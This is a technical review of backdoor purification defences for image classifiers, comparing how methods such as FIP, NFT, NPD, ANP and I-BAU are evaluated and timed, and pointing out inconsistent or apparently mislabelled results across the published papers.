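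The gaps in reporting clean accuracy look more serious than the gap in reporting time, at least for purification. An ASR without a clean accuracy is close to meaningless for a purified model, since a ruined model can have an ASR of zero. If 80% of security papers give an ASR and only 39% give a clean accuracy, at least 41% give an ASR without a clean accuracy. At the AI conferences, the minimum is 17%.

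But these shares probably overstate the problem for purification. The papers that introduced NAD, FT-SAM and NPD all report both numbers, as is normal for this kind of defence. Other kinds need other metrics, since a method that detects backdoors without changing the model has no purified accuracy to report. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), an earlier survey, lists precision, recall and F1-score (a combination of the two) for detection methods, and clean accuracy and ASR for most of the rest. For defences with a mathematical guarantee, it lists clean accuracy and two measures of how often the guarantee holds. Abad and colleagues also complain that papers use different names for the same metric, which makes it easy to miss one when coding papers for a survey.

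The surveys define the ASR and the poisoning rate differently. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the ASR over all test images, including those that truly belong to the target class, while *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) excludes those images. As the denominator of the poisoning rate, the first survey uses the whole training set and the second uses only the clean images.

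### Datasets, attacks and rival defences

Most of the 183 papers test a defence on three datasets, with one to three types of model and one to five attacks, and compare it with five or six others. Papers rarely use more than six datasets. A few compare their method with no other defence.

CIFAR-10 is by far the most common dataset. Only about 20% of papers use the full thousand-class ImageNet, so running times on it are probably very rare. If papers that use ImageNet were as likely to report a time as other papers, only about two of the 183 would do both.

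Abad and colleagues report that 73% of defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In their conclusion, they write that 73% were evaluated *only* on those two datasets, which conflicts with their finding that papers usually use three. If 73% of papers used no other datasets, at most 27% could use three or more. The first version is therefore the one to rely on. About three quarters of papers use at least one of these two easy datasets, and many of them also use a harder one.

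Researchers mostly test defences against old attacks. The two most common, BadNets and Blended, both date from 2017. Abad and colleagues list SIG as the newest of the five most used attacks and date it to 2021, but Dunnett and colleagues cite the conference paper that introduced it in 2019. The reference that Abad and colleagues give for SIG leads to a different paper, about traces that backdoors leave in a network's weights. A table of 183 papers will contain some errors, and this one doesn't change the overall conclusion. The defences used for comparison are also old, and the newest of the five most common is ABL, from 2021. A paper can therefore report that its defence outperformed every other defence it tested without having tested a recent one.

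The most common poisoning rates are 1% and 5%. About a tenth of papers use 20%, and about one in twenty uses a rate as low as 0.5%. Many papers leave out the attack success rate before the defence, so readers can't work out how much it dropped.

Most defence papers do not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. The share that do has grown over the years, although Abad and colleagues call some of the information vague. This gap is serious for purification, because defenders may purify a clean model that they suspect has a backdoor.

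### Surveys of purification alone

Dunnett and colleagues reviewed a much smaller and more uniform group, 18 methods that repair an image classifier after training. They accepted highly ranked journals as well as conferences, so their review gives a rough check on what Abad and colleagues' choice of venues leaves out. Fourteen of the 18 methods appeared at the nine conferences Abad and colleagues searched, and Abad and colleagues added another, fine-pruning, by hand. The larger survey therefore omits three of the 18, or about one in six. These are CLP, FT-SAM and BAERASER, which reconstructs the trigger and then trains the model to forget it. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that their nine conferences miss good work and that they considered no journals.

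Of the 18 methods, only SAU (shared adversarial unlearning) was tested for robust accuracy in its original paper. SAU searches for changes to an image that mislead the original model and the repaired one in the same way. For the other 17, readers can't tell from the original papers how much of the drop in ASR came from correct labels and how much from different wrong ones.

To measure this themselves, Dunnett and colleagues use the recovery difference ratio, which compares robust accuracy (RA) after purification with clean accuracy before it:

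$$\mathrm{RDR} = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{RA}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

A lower ratio is better. If a Tiny ImageNet model had a clean accuracy of 56% and now labels 56% of triggered images correctly, the ratio is 0. If it labels only 42% correctly, the ratio is 25%. A perfect repair therefore gets a perfect score even on a hard dataset, whereas BackdoorBench's robust improvement rate could reach only about 78% for this model. The loss of clean accuracy is also divided by the starting clean accuracy, for the same reason.

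They also looked at whether developers had checked how much the results depend on the method's settings. Twelve of the 18 methods have at least one adjustable weight of the kind they counted, usually one that balances two aims in training. The developers of eight of these tested the effect of changing it in at least one situation. The developers of the other four, NPD, SAU, Neural Cleanse and MESA (another method that reconstructs triggers), did not. The remaining six methods count as having no such weight, but they may still have other settings to tune. For example, the developers of FT-SAM, one of the six, varied the perturbation size between datasets. Most of these papers give little indication of how many trial runs a defence would need.

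Dunnett and colleagues did not use time as a measure, but it limited what they could test. They ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10 because the computation it needs grows with the number of classes, and they left out another method because a fair test would have needed several extra datasets and too much computation. Eight of the 18 methods search for something that resembles the trigger, which often takes much of the running time.

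### What the surveys recommend

Abad and colleagues ask every developer to report a defence's execution time and compare it with the time taken without the defence on identical hardware. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend reporting the computation a defence uses, the delay it adds, and any harm to performance on ordinary inputs.

The comparison with no defence works well for some methods. If a defence changes the training procedure, the baseline is ordinary training, and a result such as "1.8 times as long" carries over fairly well to other machines. If a defence screens inputs, the baseline is the time the model normally takes to classify an image. For purification, however, the baseline is zero, so there is no ratio to calculate. A purification paper needs a different baseline, such as the time taken by plain fine-tuning on the same clean set or by retraining from scratch.

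Second, they ask for repeated runs. In their own experiments, the ASR after purification and other defences often varied widely between runs, even when clean accuracy was stable. They recommend reporting the average with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average).

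These measures can give very different impressions of an ASR. Suppose a defender runs a method ten times, and it leaves an ASR of 0% in nine runs and 90% in the tenth. The average is 9% and the standard deviation is about 28 points, but the interquartile range is 0, which suggests perfect consistency. The coefficient of variation becomes large whenever the average is close to zero. A defence that leaves an average ASR of 1% with a standard deviation of 1 point has a coefficient of 100%, while one that leaves 40% with a standard deviation of 8 points has a coefficient of only 20%, although it is not the more dependable of the two. For ASR, the standard deviation together with the worst run would be more useful than either of the other measures.

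Abad and colleagues also say that a developer who runs rival defences at their default settings should do the same with the new one, and that a developer who tunes one defence should put the same effort into tuning the others. This is sensible but doesn't remove all of the new defence's advantage. Its defaults usually come from its developer's own experiments, often on CIFAR-10, so a comparison on CIFAR-10 at default settings still favours a defence whose defaults suit that dataset.

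One proposal is a public list of baseline results that every new paper would include, so that researchers don't have to rerun existing defences. This would work for attack success rate and clean accuracy, provided that papers use the same attacked models, but not for purification time, which depends on the GPU. To compare speed, researchers would still have to rerun the existing defences, or at least time one standard job on both their own machine and the one used for the list.

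## Comparisons published by the inventors of defences

A paper that introduces a defence usually includes a table comparing it with older ones. Inventors of fast methods have a reason to include running times, so these tables are an easy place to find purification time and backdoor removal measured together. Karim and colleagues treat the two as the standard tests of any backdoor defence, and they built a fast version of their method, FIP, to do well on both. Their work illustrates how such comparisons are made and where they mislead.

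### How FIP works

FIP fine-tunes the backdoored model on the clean set while minimising

$$L(\theta) + \eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar{F}_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \bar{\theta}_i)^2$$

$L$ is the ordinary classification error on the clean images, $\theta$ is the model's current weights, and $\bar{\theta}$ is its weights before purification. The constants $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the two penalties.

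The first penalty discourages sharp minima by penalising $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, the trace of the Fisher information matrix $F$. This trace is the average squared length of the gradient that a clean image produces. Karim and colleagues wanted to penalise the largest curvature of the error, but calculating all the curvatures at every step would take too long. They use the trace instead because it approximates the sum of the curvatures, and the largest curvature can't exceed that sum when none is negative.

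The second penalty protects clean accuracy by discouraging changes to the weights that most affect the model's outputs on clean images. $\bar{F}_{ii}$ measures this effect for weight $i$, and FIP calculates it once, before purification starts.

The fast version trains only each layer's singular values. In the paper's example layer, the 819,200 weights fit into a matrix $W$ with 256 rows and 3,200 columns, which a singular value decomposition splits into three parts:

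$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are patterns that the layer responds to, the columns of $U$ are the outputs those patterns produce, and each number in $\sigma$ is the strength of one connection between them. A matrix with 256 rows has at most 256 strengths. Fast FIP freezes $U$ and $V$ and learns only how far to shift each strength, which cannot fall below zero. The defender can therefore strengthen or weaken the layer's response to existing patterns but cannot add new ones.

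Training 1/3,200 as many parameters speeds up the run by a factor of less than 3,200, because every update still passes the clean images forward through the whole network and the gradients back through it.

### What FIP removed

Karim and colleagues tested FIP against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet. They altered 10% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet, except that the clean-label attacks SIG and CLB used a rate of 80%. They used PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the average drops in percentage points, as the paper prints them.

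| Defence | ASR drop, CIFAR-10 | ACC drop, CIFAR-10 | ASR drop, ImageNet | ACC drop, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIP | 95.86 | 2.28 | 95.44 | 2.40 |
| FT-SAM | 94.29 | 4.53 | 94.80 | 4.24 |
| RNP | 92.06 | 2.95 | 89.37 | 3.66 |
| I-BAU | 90.75 | 4.96 | 90.54 | 5.95 |
| ANP | 90.34 | 4.57 | 88.38 | 5.11 |
| AWM | 90.31 | 4.42 | 90.21 | 4.77 |

FIP has the best figure in every column. It removes backdoors slightly better than FT-SAM, by 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet. The difference in accuracy matters more, because FT-SAM loses almost twice as much accuracy as FIP on both datasets.

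The same paper reports a test on a model with no backdoor, which many defence papers leave out. FIP lowered the clean accuracy of such a model from 95.21% to 94.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.06% to 75.51% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, FT-SAM and I-BAU each lowered it by more than five points. A company that purifies every model it downloads would incur this loss of accuracy nearly every time, since most of those models presumably have no backdoor.

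FIP did worse than its average against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, the composite attack (CBA), whose trigger combines features of two ordinary images, still succeeded 14.60% of the time after FIP, although this was the lowest rate among the six defences. FBA, which uses a generated change of style as its trigger, succeeded 6.21% of the time. Karim and colleagues also tried four attacks on three different network designs, VGG-16, EfficientNet and a small vision transformer, and found success rates between 1.36% and 3.63% after FIP.

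Differences of a percentage point or less mean little in these tables. FT-SAM left a lower ASR than FIP on three of the 14 CIFAR-10 attacks (SIG, CLB and ISSBA, which is another name for SSBA). In the main table, FIP's ASR is 0.92% for SIG, against 0.73% for FT-SAM, and 2.04% for CLB. But another table in the same paper gives FIP 0.12% for SIG and 1.04% for CLB, which would put it below FT-SAM on both attacks.

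The text of these papers is also less reliable than their tables. Karim and colleagues write that ANP, AWM and I-BAU became significantly less effective on ImageNet, but in their table the drop in ASR changes by only 0.10 points for AWM and 0.21 for I-BAU. Only ANP's drop changes noticeably, by about two points.

### How long FIP took

Karim and colleagues timed FIP on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 and also ran the fast version with each penalty switched off. The times below are averages over all 14 attacks, and the ASR and accuracy figures are averages over the eight for which the paper gives results for every version.

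| Version | Time (seconds) | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FIP | 91.7 | 1.8% | 89.1% |
| Fast FIP | 20.8 | 1.5% | 89.6% |
| Fast FIP without the sharpness penalty | 14.4 | 4.6% | 90.0% |
| Fast FIP without the accuracy penalty | 18.6 | 1.4% | 86.9% |

The fast version is 4.4 times as fast as the full one and no worse at either task. The paper's abstract rounds this up to almost five. The fast version's 20.8 seconds exclude the 3.63-second decomposition, which full FIP doesn't need. Including it raises the total to 24.4 seconds and reduces the speed-up to 3.8 times. Karim and colleagues call this extra time, a 17% increase, insignificant. It is small compared with the gap to rival methods but would matter when comparing FIP with a defence that takes 25 seconds.

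The table also shows that fine-tuning the strengths on clean images without the sharpness penalty lowers the ASR from almost 100% to 4.6%. Adding the penalty lowers it by another three points and accounts for nearly a third of the running time, even though the program calculates the penalty's gradient only once every ten updates. Karim and colleagues present sharpness as the key to removing a backdoor, and for BadNets the steepest curvature falls from 573.8 to 2.79. But it also falls to 8.42 under ANP, which isn't designed to reduce it. These results show that flatter minima accompany backdoor removal, but not that flatness causes most of it.

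FIP's inventors report that it is almost five times as fast as FT-SAM. Nearly all of that advantage comes from training only the singular values, since full FIP takes 91.7 seconds, close to the 98.7 seconds that a related paper reports for FT-SAM on the same type of GPU. This shortcut isn't specific to FIP, so a developer could also try it with FT-SAM or plain fine-tuning.

### Times on ImageNet

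The FIP paper reports results on ImageNet but no running times for it, in either the main text or the appendix. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by largely the same team, does report ImageNet running times. It introduced NGF, which trains only the network's last layer and multiplies each update by the inverse of the Fisher matrix to adjust the step to the local curvature. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning of that layer left BadNets with an ASR of 98.27%, while NGF reduced it to 1.86%. Inverting the matrix for a whole network would be impractical, which is one reason NGF is restricted to a single layer.

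| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning of all layers (seconds) | NGF (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 38.3 | 2.0 |
| GTSRB | 96.2 | 47.4 | 2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 637.6 | 374.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | 2,771.6 | 1,681.4 | 1.6 |

On ImageNet, then, NGF needed 28 minutes and plain fine-tuning 46, again on an RTX 3090. NGF's advantage shrinks as the datasets get larger.

NGF takes 38 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 28 minutes on ImageNet, mainly because ImageNet images are larger and go through a larger network. On CIFAR-10, NGF makes 100 passes over 500 images, or 50,000 image presentations. On ImageNet, it makes two passes over about 38,400 images, or about 76,800 presentations. The ImageNet run therefore takes 44 times as long with only 1.5 times as many presentations.

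NGF's times allow a rough estimate for FIP, which uses the same number of images and passes on ImageNet. If FIP's time per image grows by the same factor as NGF's, about 29, fast FIP would need around half an hour per ImageNet model, plus the time for the decomposition. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because FIP trains every layer and NGF trains only one.

Half an hour is still very short compared with retraining. The ImageNet models in the FIP paper were trained for 200 passes over 1.28 million images, which is about 3,300 times as many image presentations as purification used. On CIFAR-10 the factor is 500. The comparison favours purification more on ImageNet, the dataset for which these papers include the least information about time.

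### NFT

*Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) introduced NFT in the same year as FIP. Four of FIP's five authors also worked on NFT. Each paper cites the other method as concurrent work but leaves it out of its comparison.

NFT is based on the observation that a defender who had the trigger could teach the model to ignore it by adding it to clean images, keeping the correct labels and fine-tuning on the result. I-BAU and AWM search for substitute triggers, which is slow. NFT instead uses MixUp, which blends images and their labels in the same proportion. For a simple two-class network, NFT's developers prove that the error on blended images is at least as large as the error on correctly labelled images containing a trigger below a certain size. Reducing the error on blended images therefore limits the error on images with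 such triggers.

To preserve accuracy, NFT limits how far each neuron's mask value can fall from 1. The limit depends on the layer and allows more change in later layers. Unlike ANP, NFT never deletes a neuron completely. It also uses a penalty to keep the masks close to 1, which matters most when clean images are scarce.

On CIFAR-10, NFT reduced the attack success rate by an average of 95.56 points and accuracy by 1.81 points. On ImageNet, the reductions were 94.03 and 2.84 points. Its developers also timed it against five other defences on an RTX 3090, averaging over the same 14 attacks.

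| Defence | Time (seconds) | Compared with NFT |
|---|---|---|
| NFT | 28.4 | |
| I-BAU | 92.5 | 3.3 times as long |
| FT-SAM | 98.7 | 3.5 times |
| RNP | 102.6 | 3.6 times |
| AWM | 112.5 | 4.0 times |
| ANP | 118.1 | 4.2 times |

The choice of MixUp is critical to NFT. With MixUp, the attack success rate of Blended fell to 0.31%. With CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, it stayed at 99.58%, although BadNets fell to 7.42% and SIG to 6.31%. With AugMix and Cutout, two other ways of altering training images, Blended stayed at 100%. A defender who had tried only BadNets and SIG would not have known that the other choices fail against Blended. NFT's good results therefore depend partly on its developers having tested the options against known attacks.

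A comparison of the two papers' results shows that FIP removes 0.30 points more ASR than NFT on CIFAR-10 but loses 0.47 points more accuracy. On ImageNet, FIP is better on both measures. FIP takes 24.4 seconds, including its decomposition, compared with 28.4 seconds for NFT, although NFT makes twice as many passes over the clean set. Figures for the same defence vary so much between the two papers that none of these differences would justify choosing one defence over the other.

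### NPD

Zhu and colleagues took a different approach to speed with NPD, which still searches for trigger-like perturbations but trains only one added layer. The search is necessary against some attacks. When they trained the layer only to classify clean images, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.63% for Blended and 95.90% for LF, an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger. With the full training objective, the ASR fell to 0.41% and 0.21%, but accuracy was one to two points lower. Both versions worked against BadNets, with an ASR of 1.18% even without the search.

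Zhu and colleagues' timing comparison, in which NPD was narrowly the fastest, also included EP, which prunes neurons with unusual distributions of activity. EP took 131.84 seconds with 2,500 clean images and a PreAct-ResNet18. Zhu and colleagues list the GPU as an RTX 4090Ti, which NVIDIA had not released, so nobody can repeat the measurement on the stated hardware.

NPD's results on Tiny ImageNet show a loss of clean accuracy that doesn't appear in its CIFAR-10 results. For the BadNets model, NPD reduced the ASR from 99.90% to 2.51%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.12% to 49.79%. EP did better on both measures for this model, with an ASR of 0.02% and a clean accuracy of 54.00%. Against Blended, however, EP left an ASR of 88.88%, compared with 0.12% for NPD.

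### The same defences in different papers

A baseline is an older defence that an inventor runs for comparison. If several papers use the same baseline, readers can check whether the papers report similar results for it. ANP and I-BAU are baselines in all four papers. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

| Paper | ASR left for FBA: ANP | ASR left for FBA: I-BAU | Average ASR drop: ANP | Average ASR drop: I-BAU | Seconds: ANP | Seconds: I-BAU |
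|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGF paper | 66.70% | 10.66% | 87.59 | 87.82 | | |
| NFT paper | 7.95% | 66.70% | 92.63 | 88.10 | 118.1 | 92.5 |
| FIP paper | 11.95% | 16.70% | 90.34 | 90.32 (printed as 90.75) | | |
| NPD paper | | | 71.91 | 88.80 | 58.75 | 57.23 |

The averages cover 13 attacks for NGF, 14 for NFT and FIP, and eight for NPD, so the rows are not all comparable. The NFT and FIP rows should be comparable with each other, because both papers used the same attacks and their undefended models have identical ASRs and almost identical accuracies. Both papers also describe the same settings for the two baselines, with 500 passes over 1% of the training data for ANP and ten passes over 5% for I-BAU.

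I-BAU left FBA with an attack success rate of 66.70% in one paper and 16.70% in the other. The 50-point gap is too large to come from sampling error on CIFAR-10's test set, which is about half a percentage point, and no difference in the settings that the papers describe can explain it.

The order of ANP and I-BAU also differs between the two papers. ANP leads by 4.5 points in the NFT paper, while I-BAU leads by 0.4 in the printed averages of the FIP paper. The I-BAU lead is due to an arithmetic error, since the individual I-BAU results in that paper average 90.32, which makes the two defences practically equal. The NFT paper has similar errors. Its individual results give FT-SAM an average drop of 91.61 rather than the printed 92.61, which moves FT-SAM from just above RNP to just below it.

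Whether ANP or I-BAU is better depends on two attacks, FBA and CBA, for which the papers report different results. Over the other 12 attacks, I-BAU leaves a slightly lower average ASR than ANP in both papers (3.8% against 4.8% in the NFT paper and 7.1% against 7.3% in the FIP paper).

### Results that reappear under other names

The figure of 66.70% also appears in the NGF paper, but for ANP. For all 13 attacks on CIFAR-10 in that paper, the ASR listed for ANP equals the one listed for I-BAU in the NFT paper, to two decimal places. The NGF paper's 13 ASRs for AWM likewise match the NFT paper's for FT-SAM, and 12 of its 13 for plain fine-tuning match the NFT paper's for ANP.

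Two different defences would not agree this closely by chance, so at least one of the papers must have mislabelled these results. The FIP paper is also inconsistent about which defence produced a result. In a test with 25% of the training data poisoned, its table lists an ASR of 29.96% against Blended for AWM, but the accompanying text gives the same figure for ANP.

Some results for the new methods are also identical. FIP and NGF train different parts of the network with different optimisers, but they leave exactly the same ASR for nine of the 13 CIFAR-10 attacks that both papers cover, including BadNets (1.86%) and Blended (0.38%). FIP and NFT have the same ASR for three of 14 attacks, and the same label correction rate in all six cases that the NFT paper reports.

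These three papers are not independent tests, whatever caused the overlap. Their figures for ANP, I-BAU, AWM and FT-SAM are poor evidence of how those defences perform, because a reader can't tell which defence produced which column. The overlap also weakens the evidence for FIP and NFT, though both have public code that other researchers can run to check the results.

### The same baselines on different clocks

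The running time reported for the same defence also varies between papers. ANP took 118.1 seconds in the NFT paper and 58.75 seconds in the NPD paper, while I-BAU took 92.5 and 57.23 seconds. If a faster GPU were the only difference, both times should have fallen by roughly the same percentage, but ANP's fell by 50% and I-BAU's by 38%. ANP was therefore 28% slower than I-BAU in the NFT paper but only 3% slower in the NPD paper.

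Differences in settings explain some of this. Both papers gave I-BAU 2,500 clean images, but it ran for ten passes in the NFT paper and five in the NPD paper. Each pass took longer in the NPD paper, at 11.4 seconds against 9.3, even though the graphics card was probably newer. ANP used 500 images in the NFT paper and 2,500 in the NPD paper. Batch sizes and software may also have differed.

I-BAU's developers reported a time of 7.35 seconds in 2021, but they measured the time until the defence took effect, while the later papers timed a complete run. The published CIFAR-10 times for I-BAU can therefore all be correct even though they differ by a factor of more than 12.

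By each inventor's own figures, I-BAU (2021) is both the oldest and the fastest defence discussed here. The later defences took 38.3 seconds (NGF, 2023), 55.16 seconds (NPD, 2023), 28.4 seconds (NFT, 2024) and 20.8 seconds (FIP, 2024). In the later inventors' own comparisons, however, I-BAU is slower than each new method. Both rankings come from real measurements, but with different starting and stopping points.

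Published results differ more on larger datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU left BadNets with an ASR of 7.23% in the FIP paper and 95.92% in the NPD paper. Here the settings did differ. Karim and colleagues gave I-BAU 10% of the training data on a ResNet-34 with a poisoning rate of 5%, while Zhu and colleagues gave it 5% on a PreAct-ResNet18 with a poisoning rate of 10%. The two results are not enough to determine which of these differences mattered.

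Against the same attack on this dataset, ANP was less effective in the FIP paper than in the NPD paper, but it also reduced accuracy less. It left an ASR of 8.84% and lost about six points of accuracy in the FIP paper, compared with 0.00% and almost nine points in the NPD paper.

### Why a winning row is not a ranking

In each of these four papers, the new method outperforms its rivals on average. One would expect this even if all the defences were equally good, provided that the inventors tuned their own method and ran the others without tuning them. Karim and colleagues chose FIP's settings separately for each dataset. For ANP and AWM on CIFAR-10, they used the public code or the published default settings.

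An inventor's table is better evidence that a defence works than that it beats its competitors. If the figures belong to the method named above them, FIP's results show that, with at least one choice of settings, it removes these 14 backdoors from a CIFAR-10 model in about 24 seconds on an RTX 3090. A poor result for a competing method in the same table does not weaken this evidence. But the claim that FIP beats I-BAU also depends on how well Karim and colleagues ran I-BAU, and the published figures for that defence against a single attack range from 7% to 96%.

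## Experiments that vary the defender's budget

The two papers that disagree about I-BAU on Tiny ImageNet differed in several settings at once, so experiments that change one part of the defender's budget at a time give better evidence. The budget includes clean images, passes over them, computing time, memory and tuning effort. Changing it can reverse the ranking of two defences.

### The number of clean images

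Karim and colleagues tested three defences on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, giving each defence between 10 and 500 clean images. Before purification, the model had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 92.96%. Each cell gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy after purification.

| Clean images | ANP | FT-SAM | FIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.73% / 56.28% | 10.46% / 74.10% | 7.38% / 83.82% |
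| 50 | 13.66% / 83.99% | 8.51% / 83.63% | 5.91% / 86.82% |
| 100 | 8.35% / 84.47% | 7.38% / 83.71% | 4.74% / 86.90% |
| 250 | 5.72% / 84.70% | 5.16% / 84.52% | 4.61% / 87.08% |
| 350 | 3.78% / 85.26% | 4.14% / 85.80% | 2.45% / 87.74% |
| 500 | 2.84% / 85.96% | 3.74% / 86.17% | 1.86% / 89.32% |

FIP removes most of the backdoor with ten images, one from each class, but loses more than nine points of accuracy. With 500 images, it loses fewer than four. ANP fails with ten images, and most of its improvement comes between ten and 50.

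The ANP column may contain another defence's results. In the same paper's main comparison, also with 500 images, ANP leaves an ASR of 6.87% and an accuracy of 86.92%. The ANP column here shows 2.84% and 85.96%, which are I-BAU's figures in that comparison. The FT-SAM and FIP figures for 500 images match the main comparison.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with NPD, ANP and I-BAU on three attacks. In the table below, the column for 2,500 images comes from their main comparison. Each cell again gives ASR, then clean accuracy.

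| Attack | Defence | 2,500 images | 500 images | 250 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | NPD | 1.26% / 88.93% | 1.38% / 87.58% | 0.27% / 87.80% | 0.20% / 86.91% |
| BadNets | ANP | 3.83% / 91.65% | 5.50% / 91.53% | 2.03% / 90.81% | 1.52% / 85.57% |
| BadNets | I-BAU | 4.48% / 87.43% | 7.74% / 65.41% | 2.02% / 66.05% | 22.10% / 64.60% |
| SSBA | NPD | 2.77% / 90.88% | 0.43% / 90.48% | 10.03% / 90.80% | 8.97% / 89.48% |
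| SSBA | ANP | 16.18% / 92.02% | 28.67% / 92.06% | 27.61% / 92.13% | 22.28% / 88.31% |
| SSBA | I-BAU | 2.89% / 86.53% | 17.73% / 84.21% | 51.90% / 76.84% | 98.37% / 67.48% |
| LF | NPD | 0.21% / 90.06% | 0.99% / 90.21% | 0.50% / 89.28% | 10.83% / 88.18% |
| LF | ANP | 26.38% / 92.53% | 46.70% / 92.74% | 18.02% / 92.28% | 18.77% / 89.99% |
| LF | I-BAU | 11.99% / 88.92% | 19.34% / 83.91% | 99.42% / 70.12% | 99.31% / 70.26% |

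I-BAU removes more of the SSBA and LF backdoors than ANP does when it has 500 or more clean images, but far less when it has 250 or fewer. With 250 images, it leaves the LF model with a higher ASR than the original 99.06% and a lower accuracy than the original 93.01%. A ranking of ANP and I-BAU by ASR on these attacks therefore means little without the size of the clean set.

ANP's ASR is lower with 50 images than with 500 on all three attacks, the opposite of the trend in Karim and colleagues' table. But ANP also loses more accuracy with 50 images, nearly six points more on BadNets. This is probably because mask values fall further when they are fitted to very few images, so the same threshold deletes more neurons. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude from ASR alone that ANP needs less data.

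In the NFT paper, Karim and colleagues compared NFT and AWM against WaNet and LIRA, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger. With ten images, NFT left ASRs of 5.85% and 6.48% respectively, while AWM left 83.01% and 91.45%. With 100 images, AWM's ASRs fell to 7.23% and 10.83%. AWM is supposed to work with as few as ten CIFAR-10 images, so with that few it either fails on these attacks or needs different settings from those used here.

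Using fewer clean images also reduces the number of updates, unless the defender adds passes. NPD's 50 passes come to about 1,000 updates with 2,500 images but only 50 updates with 50 images. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to a small clean set may therefore come from stopping too early. Keeping the number of updates fixed would separate the two effects. The tables also give one figure per condition with no measure of spread, and with ten images the result could depend heavily on which ten the defender has.

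### Where the clean images come from

Most comparisons use clean images from the model's training set, but a defender who has downloaded a model may have to collect them elsewhere. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the clean set at 5% of the size of the training set and changed only its source.

The researchers trained the backdoored models on 95% of the original training images and kept the other 5% as one clean set. Another set contained clean images that the model had already seen in training, chosen with perfect knowledge of which images the attacker had altered. They also tried images with altered brightness, synthetic images from generative models and, for CIFAR-10, shrunken ImageNet photographs. The table shows a BadNets model's clean accuracy after purification.

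| Defence | Reserved | Altered brightness | Synthetic | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPD | 87.85% | 87.58% | 87.30% | 84.33% |
| ANP | 89.03% | 86.91% | 88.44% | 82.74% |
| SAU | 86.79% | 87.58% | 88.50% | 79.87% |
| FT-SAM | 90.20% | 89.72% | 87.82% | 79.66% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.72% | 88.23% | 86.19% | 76.42% |

The ASR was below 3.3% in all 20 of these results, so the source of the images affected accuracy much more than it affected backdoor removal. FT-SAM was the most accurate of the five defences with reserved images but was less accurate than NPD, ANP and SAU with ImageNet photographs. NPD lost the least accuracy, probably because it trains only its one added layer. Fine-tuning changes every layer, so it can overwrite more of what the model learned from its original images.

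The damage was worse on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset. With synthetic images, FT-SAM reduced the accuracy of a model with a BadNets backdoor to 15.39%. Zhu and colleagues' model for the same dataset and attack started at about 56%. The ASR after FT-SAM was only 0.04%, but a model that has lost most of its accuracy can easily have a low ASR.

Images that the model has already seen preserve accuracy best but can leave more of the backdoor intact. Wei and colleagues found this for plain fine-tuning against the Blended attack. They attribute it to unfamiliar images pushing the weights further from their backdoored starting point. This is plausible because a model gets only weak gradients from clean images it already classifies correctly.

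The source of the clean images also makes papers harder to compare. According to Wei and colleagues, the images came from the training set in the papers on ANP, NAD, FT-SAM and NPD, but were new to the model in those on I-BAU and fine-pruning. Two defences can therefore both be tested with 5% clean data and still face tasks of different difficulty.

Wei and colleagues propose guided input calibration (GIC), which adjusts unsuitable images before purification. It makes small changes to each image so that the backdoored model classifies it correctly with more confidence. On ImageNet, GIC raised the accuracy of plain fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06%. It takes 100 optimisation steps per image, roughly as much computation as 100 extra passes over the clean set. A fair timing comparison would include these steps.

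### Unequal passes in one comparison

A table can compare defences that had different budgets without showing those budgets. The appendix of the FIP paper lists how many clean images each defence received and how many passes it made over them. Multiplying the two numbers gives the number of times the defence processed a clean image.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
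| FIP | 500 × 50 = 25,000 | 5,000 × 15 = 75,000 | 38,400 × 2 = 76,800 |
| I-BAU | 2,500 × 10 = 25,000 | 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 | 64,000 × 2 = 128,000 |
| ANP | 500 × 500 = 250,000 | 5,000 × 30 = 150,000 | 38,400 × 3 = 115,200 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 500 × 125 = 62,500 | 5,000 × 25 = 125,000 | 38,400 × 3 = 115,200 |

AWM had the same number of passes as ANP on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. On ImageNet, every defence used 3% of the training data except I-BAU, which used 5%.

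FIP outperformed its rivals without using the most data or passes. On CIFAR-10 its rivals had at least as many image presentations, and I-BAU had five times as many clean images. But ANP's advantage over FIP in image presentations shrank as the datasets grew, from ten times as many on CIFAR-10 to twice as many on Tiny ImageNet and 1.5 times as many on ImageNet. Karim and colleagues attribute ANP's weaker results on larger datasets to the difficulty of finding vulnerable neurons in a large network. Stopping ANP too soon could also explain them, and the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

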